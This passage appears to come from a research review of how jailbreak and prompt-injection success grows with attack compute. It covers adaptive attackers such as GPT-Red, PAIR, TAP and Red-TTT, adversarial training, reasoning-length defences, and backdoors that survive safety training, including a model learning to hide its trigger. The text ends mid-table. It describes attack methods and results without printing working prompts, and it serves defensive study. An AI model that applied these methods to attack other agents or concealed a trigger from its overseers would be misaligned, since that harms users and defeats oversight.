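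A ceiling below 1 means the attack never succeeds on some requests. This happens when there are no new prompts left to send. The code disguise has eight templates, and He and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero, so a ninth call would only have repeated an earlier one. Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, can always produce another variation.

If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, converting attempts into FLOPs only rescales the horizontal axis, so the exponent of a power law or the height of a ceiling stays the same. If later attempts use more compute, for example because the attacker model has to reread a growing history, success will level off sooner when plotted against FLOPs than against attempts.

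Averaged over five models, TAP broke 45.2% of JailbreakBench requests within 10 calls to the target, 59.6% within 30 and 71.6% within 100. The gain per call shrank, but the success rate showed no sign of a ceiling within 100 calls. The share of requests still unbroken fell as a nearly steady power law, with an exponent of about 0.28 between 10 and 30 calls and 0.29 between 30 and 100. Best-of-N sampling had a higher exponent, which rose from 0.38 to 0.53 over the same ranges, so it drew level with TAP at 30 calls and then pulled ahead.

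A saturating exponential fitted to TAP's results levels off near 70% of requests broken, slightly below what TAP had already achieved after 100 calls. If the power law continued instead, TAP would break about 85% of requests within 1,000 calls.

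## Attackers that learn as they search

With best-of-N sampling, each attempt at a given request succeeds with the same probability p, so the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and the thousandth is no more likely to work than the first. An adaptive attacker can raise p as the search goes on.

Let pᵢ be the chance that attempt i succeeds when all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N), which is close to e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)) when every term is small. Suppose p starts at one in a thousand and grows by 1% with each attempt. After about 240 attempts the sum reaches 1, which gives a 63% chance of success. Independent sampling, where p stays at one in a thousand, would need 1,000 attempts. If the developer makes the first attempt ten times less likely to work, independent sampling needs 10,000 attempts, but the learning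 attacker needs only about 460, an increase of about 220.

Real attackers don't improve at a steady rate, and some don't improve at all. A failed attempt helps only if it shows which changes would bring the attacker closer, and a hundred identical refusals show very little. Most adaptive attacks therefore rely on a graded signal, such as a judge's score for partial compliance or the probabilities that the target assigned to its words. Guessing a secret shows how much such a signal can be worth. Independent random guesses at a four-digit PIN take 10,000 attempts on average, but an attacker who can get the model to reveal which half of the remaining numbers contains the PIN needs at most 14. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that an attack model they trained at OpenAI learned to find a PIN by a search of this kind. (A hidden trigger may give no sign that a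 guess was close.)

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or generic optimisation methods that ignored how the defence worked. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. Their automated methods were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (which adjusts an attacker model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely), and a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

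The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that emphasise the user's instructions, and the genetic algorithm raised this to above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% on HarmBench against circuit breakers. Hughes and colleagues had broken 52% of requests against the same defence with random alterations.

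An attacker can also learn from a description of the defence. A defence called MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The genetic algorithm succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker model was given one.

These results show that the original tests were too weak, but not how much computation a successful attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computation, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it within a day. That is a reasonable standard for claiming robustness, though needing a cluster for a day would still deter many casual attackers. The researchers also gave the genetic algorithm the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking, which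 the owner of a hosted system could withhold.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the genetic algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any competitor succeeded, so the human figure is more like ASR@N with a large N than like one expert's success rate.

### Predicting success from the capability gap

Many adaptive attacks use a language model to read the target's responses and write the next prompt, and a more capable model should learn more from the same responses. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They fine-tuned 22 open models so that they would not refuse to act as attackers, and tested them against 29 targets. For each pair they ran up to four attacks, including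 PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and kept the best result. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve:

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = k × gap + b

The gap is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, after converting both to log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)). With the median values across targets, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against an equally capable target. Its success rate is 72% if it is ahead by a gap of 1, such as when it scores 73% and the target scores 50%, and 7% if it is behind by the same amount.

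The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted attack success against leading closed models well, although all of them were more capable than any of the attackers. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavier safety training, so a target's resistance depends on more than its capability.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast is speculative because it represents a human tester by an exam score of 89.8% and assumes that people attack roughly as these programs do. The formula also applies only to attackers with a limit of about 25 attempts and no special training. Panfilov and colleagues warn that training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker without changing its exam score. Two projects from 2026 have since done something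 like this.

### GPT-Red and its training game

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Wallace and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly to find prompt injections. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model, and they describe the run as the largest ever documented for safety. Each round of the training game went as follows:

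1. The training program chose a defender model, a task for it (such as searching the web or editing code), a harmful goal for the attacker, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.
2. The attacker wrote an injection, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised the injection, often several times.
3. The attacker submitted one final injection. Automated checks gave it no reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't control.
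4. The defender met the final injection in the middle of its task. The attacker earned a reward if the harmful goal was achieved, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

The defender had to finish its task, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. Defenders trained in this game also became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. Wallace and colleagues report progress by training stage and give the main run's scale only by comparison, so their results can't be used to plot attack success against FLOPs.

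Two experiments show how attack success grew with the number of calls to the defender. In the first, an attacker with fixed weights made either N independent attempts or N sequential attempts in which it could see the earlier results. Success rose with N in both cases, but it was higher for the sequential attacker, especially when N was large. Because the weights were fixed, this advantage came entirely from the information in the attacker's context. In the second experiment, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of calls, and it also tended to make more calls. The two models have the same origin, so the difference is good evidence that training can improve an attacker well beyond what its general capability would predict.

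The difference was largest on hard tasks. Wallace and colleagues gave both models ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and tracked their successes as they used more tokens. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

An attacker may not need many attempts on the real target if it can practise on a copy. GPT-Red tested messages on a simulation of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Limiting queries to the real agent would have given little protection.

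### GPT-Red compared with human testers

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human testers on 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise.

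The 13% is far below the result in Nasr and colleagues' study, where human competitors broke every scenario. The two studies used different targets and scenarios. The 13% also appears to be the success rate of individual human-written attacks, whereas the 100% is the combined result of a crowd. GPT-Red's attacks are therefore far better than a typical human attack, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red would find everything a large group of people would. Wallace and colleagues say that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

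### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. To check that the model had learned more than a list of known attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of the training. In each test, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89%.

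The improvement was largest for attacks whose injected text imitates the target's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the failure rate on direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, fell to a sixth of the rate for OpenAI's best production model four months earlier. In the competition scenarios, no human-written attack worked on GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%.

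That last figure is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could eventually break may be much higher. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but a successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be a stronger attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of attacks usually fell to new ones, which is the main reason to doubt that the 4% will last. OpenAI responds by continuing to train new attackers and defenders in turn, but only experiments that vary both budgets can show which side gains more from each round.

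### Updating the attacker during the attack

GPT-Red's weights stay fixed once training ends, but *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the attacker while it works on a single request. The method divides a budget of 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, a judge scores the eight responses on a graded scale, and one step of reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of weights added to the attacker. The method discards these added weights before the next request.

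Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, but an attack needs only one success. Hu and colleagues therefore weight each prompt in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its score and β increases from round to round. At β = 2, a prompt that scores one point more than another gets about 7.4 times the weight. The update makes prompts with above-average weight more likely and the rest less likely. Each update also includes the two best prompts from earlier rounds, so that the attacker keeps learning from them even if it doesn't generate them again.

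The attacker in every experiment was a version of Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests for which an attack succeeded within 120 attempts, averaged over three ways of producing prompts.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Independent attempts | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0 | 8.5 | 63.5 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.7 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.0 | 24.5 | 70.2 | 86.3 |
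| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3 | 20.7 | 47.2 | 63.7 |

Updating the attacker raised the average success rate across all targets from 55.9% to 72.4%. Success rose by between 9 and 23 percentage points in all 12 combinations of target and prompting method. One of the three methods used an attacker that other researchers had already trained for jailbreaking, and updating improved that attacker too.

On Llama 3 8B with the simplest prompting method, the success rate rose from 49% to 66%, and the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match it. The multiple is so large partly because the fixed attacker improved slowly. Between 120 and roughly 2,000 attempts, the share of requests it had failed to break fell only from 51% to 34%, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.14. Hu and colleagues measured the multiple for this one model and prompting method and don't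 claim that it holds for others.

Red-TTT also broke between 23% and 69% of the requests that the fixed attacker had failed to break in 120 attempts. At the rate just described, a second run of the fixed attacker would have broken only about 9% of them.

Counting attempts leaves out the computation used for the updates. Training on a prompt takes roughly three times as much computation as generating it, so the updates multiply the computation per attempt by less than five, not counting any extra judging. A 17-fold saving in attempts would therefore still save some computation overall.

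The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the same classifier supplied part of the training score and judged the final result, so the attacker could have learned to get high scores from that classifier without succeeding more often. Hu and colleagues checked this with a separate judge, and Red-TTT stayed ahead. Second, the gain is sensitive to the method's design. On the Llama combination, nearly every design change, such as using fewer and larger rounds or the standard weighting of scores, lowered the success rate to between 46% and 56%, close to the fixed attacker's 49%.

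PAIR and TAP also learn from feedback, but only through the text in the attacker's context, and here they did much worse than independent attempts. Hu and colleagues conclude that attackers use feedback better by updating their weights than by adding to their context. Wallace and colleagues found that learning through context did help, since their sequential attacker beat independent attempts. Their attacker was probably far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters, and may have been better at working out from a list of failures what to try next. The low figures for PAIR and TAP may also be partly due to how Hu and colleagues ran them, because TAP did far better against a similar Llama model when He and colleagues tested it.

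### More success, less variety

Training an attacker in advance takes a lot of computation, but the trained attacker can be reused in many searches. Suppose training takes as much computation as 100,000 attempts and raises p from 1% to 50%. Each success then takes two attempts on average instead of 100, so training saves computation overall after about 1,020 successes. Someone who needs a single success would use less computation by repeating an attack that needs no training, unless a trained attacker is already available. A developer who tests every new model would soon pass 1,020 successes, especially if the attacker's skill carries over to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning to attack other models, and its success also rose on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its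 training.

Many successful attacks can be close variants of one another, so counting them doesn't show how many different weaknesses a model has. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, in three separate runs, rewarding it only for success. After 24 updates, its first attempt succeeded on 58% to 81% of test requests, up from 0% to 4%. The average distance between its attacks on the same request, measured with a model that places similar texts close together, fell to between 60% and 64% of its original value.

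Part of that fall came from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 67% to 72% of the original distance remained. The strategies also changed. Requests disguised as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

The three runs together made 110,592 training attempts, of which about 28,000 succeeded. At the initial success rate of about 4%, only around 4,600 would have. By this count training greatly improved the results, but each run attacked the same 96 requests repeatedly, with attacks that grew more alike.

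The follow-up study *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause of this narrowing. Attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defender than against one that was also learning. This is evidence against the explanation that the defender learned to block most kinds of attack and left only a few that worked. After 12 updates, 50% of the original distance remained with the fixed defender and 89% with the learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Halving the attacker's learning rate also slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

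The reward is the more likely cause. The training method compares 16 attacks on the same request and trains the attacker to produce more of those that score above average. A style with even a small advantage therefore becomes more common with every update, and nothing in the reward encourages variety. By the end of the run with a learning defender, more than four-fifths of the attacks began with the same four words. The attacker had largely stopped using other openings, although attacks with them still succeeded about 52% of the time in the last six updates, compared with about 62% for the most common opening.

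Tava made only one run under each condition and didn't test a different reward, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. An automated classifier judged all the successes in both studies, and the common style may partly reflect what that classifier accepts.

This narrowing does little harm to an attacker who needs only one success, but it can cause a tester who wants to find every failure to miss most of them. Suppose a model has ten separate weaknesses, and an untrained attacker hits each of them once in a thousand attempts. The attacker needs about 100 attempts for its first success, and after 3,000 attempts it will have found nine or ten of the weaknesses. After training, the attacker hits one weakness half the time and each of the others once in 100,000 attempts. It now needs about two attempts for its first success, but after 3,000 it will probably have found only one weakness.

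A tester who looked only at the success rate would think the second attacker much better. After the developer fixed the one weakness it exploited, that attacker would stop succeeding, and the tester might also conclude that the model was safe. Giving part of the budget to an untrained attacker would guard against this mistake with little downside. Counting distinct failures instead of successes would also guard against it, although the tester would need a way to decide when two failures are the same.

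Wallace and colleagues had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender: the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which shows that the attacker had adapted to each. A tester examining one model needs varied attacks on that model, but the only evidence Wallace and colleagues offer for this kind of variety is their own impression from reading GPT-Red's attacks.

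## Experiments in which the defence also spends computing power

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker a growing budget and left the target unchanged, but a developer can also spend computing power on defence. Adversarial training, such as OpenAI's with GPT-Red, uses it before release, and the model keeps whatever protection it gains. Longer reasoning uses it on every request, because the model writes more intermediate text before it answers.

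### Attack and defence on one plot

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured attack and defence in the same unit. The researchers turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, which choose between two labels such as "spam" and "not spam", and repeated many of the tests on Qwen2.5 models. An attack succeeds if it flips a label the model had got right, so the experiment needs no judge.

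The experiments used three attacks, each of which adds a short string of tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken repeatedly tries random strings of ten tokens. GCG uses the target's gradients to optimise a string of ten tokens. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Extra attack compute had a more regular effect. The log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute, C:

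log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a × log C + k

When success is high, this formula makes the share of unbroken inputs fall as C^(−a), a power law like the one for repeated jailbreaks.

The researchers then trained the models to resist GCG, in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered.
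3. Save a copy of the model and start the next round with a stronger attack.

Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs in total, because each round used more computing power.

### The slope and the shift

For each saved copy, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute GCG needed per input to succeed on 2% of inputs. They plotted this against the compute already spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. On the spam task, each size of model gave a rising line with a slope below 1. A line with slope s corresponds to

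A = c × D^s

where A is the attack compute, D is the defence compute, and c depends on the model.

Suppose the slope s is 0.5. If a developer uses four times as much compute for training, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep success at 2%. If both sides quadruple their compute, the attacker has twice what is needed, and the success rate rises. At a slope of 1, the success rate would stay the same. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every size tested.

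The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the same training compute gave more protection. If a developer quadruples D and also moves to a larger model with three times the c, the attacker needs 2 × 3 = 6 times as much compute, which is more than the developer's fourfold increase. Howe and colleagues suggest that developers whose models keep growing could gain an advantage over attackers if the shift continues, even if the slope stays below 1 at each size.

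A reanalysis of their data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives the idea some support. Canale calculated how much defence compute it took to bring GCG's success on spam down to 10%, for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The amount grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much defence compute, but ten times as much compute for pretraining, the main stage of training. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

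The exponent is less certain than its 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 suggests. Small models went through up to 60 rounds, compared with five for large ones, which may have exaggerated how much computing power the small models' training needed. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a schedule, the interval was −0.37 to 0.87.

The slope also doesn't show which side uses less compute in total, because the attack compute is for one input, while the developer trains the model once, however many attacks follow. The 2% threshold measures only how much compute it takes to break the weakest inputs. By the log-odds formula, going from 2% to 50% success takes 49^(1/a) times as much compute, which is 49 times if a is 1 and about 2,400 times if a is 0.5. A defence that does little to delay the first break could still protect most inputs against attacks with much more compute.

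These results all come from classifiers and a single defence. Howe and colleagues note that methods that use less computing power to find attacks to train on could change the slope in the defender's favour.

### Attacks the training did not include

The slope applies when the attacker uses the same attack that the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models against other attacks.

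| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Protection against the test attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text, up to 64 steps | The same, with 128 steps | Good at every size |
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Good at every size |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Good on large models, slower or stalled on small ones |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | Unreliable at every size |
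| RandomToken at the end | GCG at the end | Some on small models, little on large ones |

Protection against BEAST is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of particular strings. But moving the GCG attack from the end of the text to the start, without changing how it works, undid most of the benefit. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of computing power, though the failure appeared at every model size.

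An attacker who can choose where to place the attack can thus avoid most of the extra compute that training was meant to require. More training against attacks at the end of the text would barely raise the compute needed for attacks at the start, so the line on a plot for attacks at the start would be nearly flat.

Training against a weak attack has a similar limit. Canale found that no tested amount of training against RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate to 10%, at any model size or on any of four tasks. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

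### Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training requires the developer to have some idea of the attacks to expect. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that doesn't require this. They had two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without training them on the attacks.

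In the main experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Attacks worked more often when the block was longer or the attacker had more attempts. But for a fixed attack budget, success usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

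In a few cases, a small increase in the model's reasoning initially helped the attacker. For example, one attack tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, and with very little reasoning the model apparently couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

The effect was smaller with human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. If attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4%. That is a useful reduction, but a persistent attacker could make up for it with about twice as many attempts.

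Zaremba and colleagues found several exceptions to the general pattern:

- **Ambiguous requests.** An attack program reworded requests for harmful help until their purpose no longer looked harmful, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers blame the grader, which counted answers that may not have broken the model's rules.
- **Images.** More reasoning helped only a little against altered pictures. On one set of 200, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the error rate fell from 46% to 39% and then levelled off.
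- **Attacks that shorten the reasoning.** A prompt that got the model to think less made o1-mini much easier to attack, though it had less effect on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers call this "nerd sniping". The extra reasoning may not be the cause, because a confusing attack could produce both long reasoning and a wrong answer.

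### Reasoning that the attacker can read

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting the model off at the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

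When only the final answer was scored, the results agreed with those of Zaremba and colleagues. The model QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its instructions also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed.

Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer reversed the trend. The share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B kept its reasoning free of the injected task fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

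Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with the formula for repeated attempts, counting reasoning tokens instead of attempts. If each token has a one in ten thousand chance of revealing something harmful, a chain of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of doing so, and a chain of 16,000 has about an 80% chance. Real tokens depend heavily on one another, so the formula explains the direction of the trend better than its size.

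The reversal comes from a different definition of success. Whether that definition is appropriate depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to steal a password needs to see it only once, so a leak in the model's reasoning is a complete success. But an attacker who injects instructions into a document usually wants to change what the model finally does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model does little harm in this case if it considers the instructions and then rejects them.

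An agent that can use tools while it reasons is an exception, because it may act before it finishes thinking. In a simulation with made-up tool calls, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't prevent this, and hidden reasoning can sometimes be extracted. In a public competition, people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

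### Reasoning depends on earlier training

McDonald and colleagues investigated why extra reasoning had helped so little with images. They suspected that a model can't apply a safety instruction to an input it has misread, and that adversarial training would help by making altered inputs more familiar. If so, extra compute while answering a request should help robust models most.

The researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images: one with no adversarial training, one with a little, and one with a lot. The attacker used the model's gradients to adjust an image's pixels step by step until the model described an object wrongly. To make the model use more computing power on defence, the researchers repeated an instruction to trust a correct written description over the image. With five repetitions, the average number of steps needed for a successful attack rose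 from 6.2 to 7.4 for the version with no adversarial training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the version with a little, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the version with a lot.

Repeating an instruction only roughly approximates reasoning, so the researchers also tested a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons at length. Longer reasoning helped substantially only after they made the model's image-reading component more robust. Another test, on images altered in advance, gave weaker support. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on the untrained LLaVA and by 9.5 and 11 points on the trained versions. The test used only 200 images, so those differences are too small to be strong evidence.

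Results from 2026 also vary widely between models. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested a single jailbreak on requests from AdvBench with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the jailbreak succeeded.

| Model | Without reasoning | With the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.0 | about 51.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8 | 76.3 |
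| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5 | 95.2 |

Reasoning almost eliminated the attack's success on gpt-oss-20b but made Qwen much easier to attack. On GPT-5, the attack's success rate was lowest at low effort, at 33.7%, and rose again at medium and high effort. The figure for GPT-5 without reasoning equals the one for GPT-5 Chat, so it may come from that separate model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting, but the model wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning each time, so the test shows little about the effect of longer reasoning.

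The paper credits the result for gpt-oss to training that taught the model to recall safety rules and apply them as it reasons. This fits the view that reasoning builds on earlier training, though the models differ in many other ways. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the attack's wording. Removing parts of the attack prompt raised its success rate against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort from 33.7% to as much as 66.0%.

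*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that reasoning can make a large difference when the model has to piece together a request's harmful purpose from details spread across a long text. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b responded safely only 7% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise the purpose. The share rose to 60% at medium effort and 76% at high effort.

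Commercial agents show no simple pattern either. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, with safeguards in place, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time when reasoning was on and never when it was off.

Longer reasoning may also leave a planted behaviour unchanged. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), models trained on tampered data inserted advertisements about 80% of the time, whatever their reasoning budget. A planted error about a concept became less common as the budget rose to 2,048 tokens, then returned at 4,096 and above.

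### Whether a failure is gone or only out of reach

If a developer trains a model on the failures that a search finds and then repeats the search, it will usually succeed less often. The training may have removed the failure, moved it to inputs that the search doesn't try, or left it as common as before on those inputs.

A hypothetical model initially fails on half of attacks, whether the added text is at the start or the end. After training against attacks at the end, it fails on 2% of them. If the training removed the underlying weakness, the model will also fail on about 2% of attacks at the start. If the training only made the model resist odd text at the end, it may still fail on 50% of attacks at the start. A search that only adds text at the end succeeds on 2% of attempts in both cases, and running it for longer only measures that rate more precisely. If the search put the text at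 the start in a tenth of its attempts, its overall success rate would be 2% in the first case and 6.8% in the second.

Howe and colleagues found that training models against GCG also protected them against BEAST, an attack they had not seen in training, but left most of their weakness to attacks placed at the start of the text. The falling curve for GCG at the end of the text did not show how far the protection extended, which became clear only from tests with other attacks.

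The gap can be even larger with a hidden trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models, so that a trigger in the prompt drew a hostile reply, and then gave them safety training. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. When none of them did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The setup made the backdoor more likely to survive, because the safety training could counteract the part of the model that held it but couldn't edit that part. Even so, the comparison shows that a large amount of safety training may achieve little if it never includes the trigger.

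An imitator makes the ambiguity more serious. Training against the misbehaviour that a search finds can reward a model for giving up the behaviour or for showing it under narrower conditions. Canale cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training taught a model to hide its trigger. If that happened, the developer's curve would improve while the behaviour became harder to find.

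A developer can learn more by reserving some search methods for testing. These should differ from the training attack in important ways, such as where the text goes or what kind of input it is. A longer run of the same attack is a poor substitute, since the trained models of every size already resisted GCG with twice as many steps. A successful held-out search shows that the failure remains, while an unsuccessful one strengthens the case that it was removed, but only for the inputs the search could reach. Once the developer trains on a search's findings, that search is no longer an independent test, and the next model needs a new one.

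## Evidence from deployed systems and human testers

Outsiders such as security firms, government institutes and members of the public carry out some of commercial developers' new searches for attacks. They test whole products, which may include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The developer can change a product overnight, and an attacker who keeps failing may lose their account. A published success rate therefore applies to a particular attacker and set of safeguards on a particular date.

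### Success rates by number of attempts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 succeeded in November. One of the card's prompt injection tests is a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios. Gray Swan took attacks that people had submitted in public contests, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked on many models. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, with Anthropic's general classifiers switched on but no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

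| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If every scenario were equally hard, the single-attempt rates would lead to success rates of 5.8% for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. The measured rates are lower, so differences in difficulty slow the rise in success even over 15 attempts. The figures for Fable 5.1 fit the formula that assumes equal difficulty, but they come from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, too few to show the shape of a curve.

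Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the contests, because attacks tailored to those models make them look worse on the benchmark. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore measures how well attacks on other models carry over to it. Someone who could test attacks on Fable 5.1 directly would probably succeed more often.

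Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, comes closer to such a person. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models. The next table shows results for Shade and for a set of browser attacks by professional testers. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

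| Attack | Attempts per scenario | Model | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
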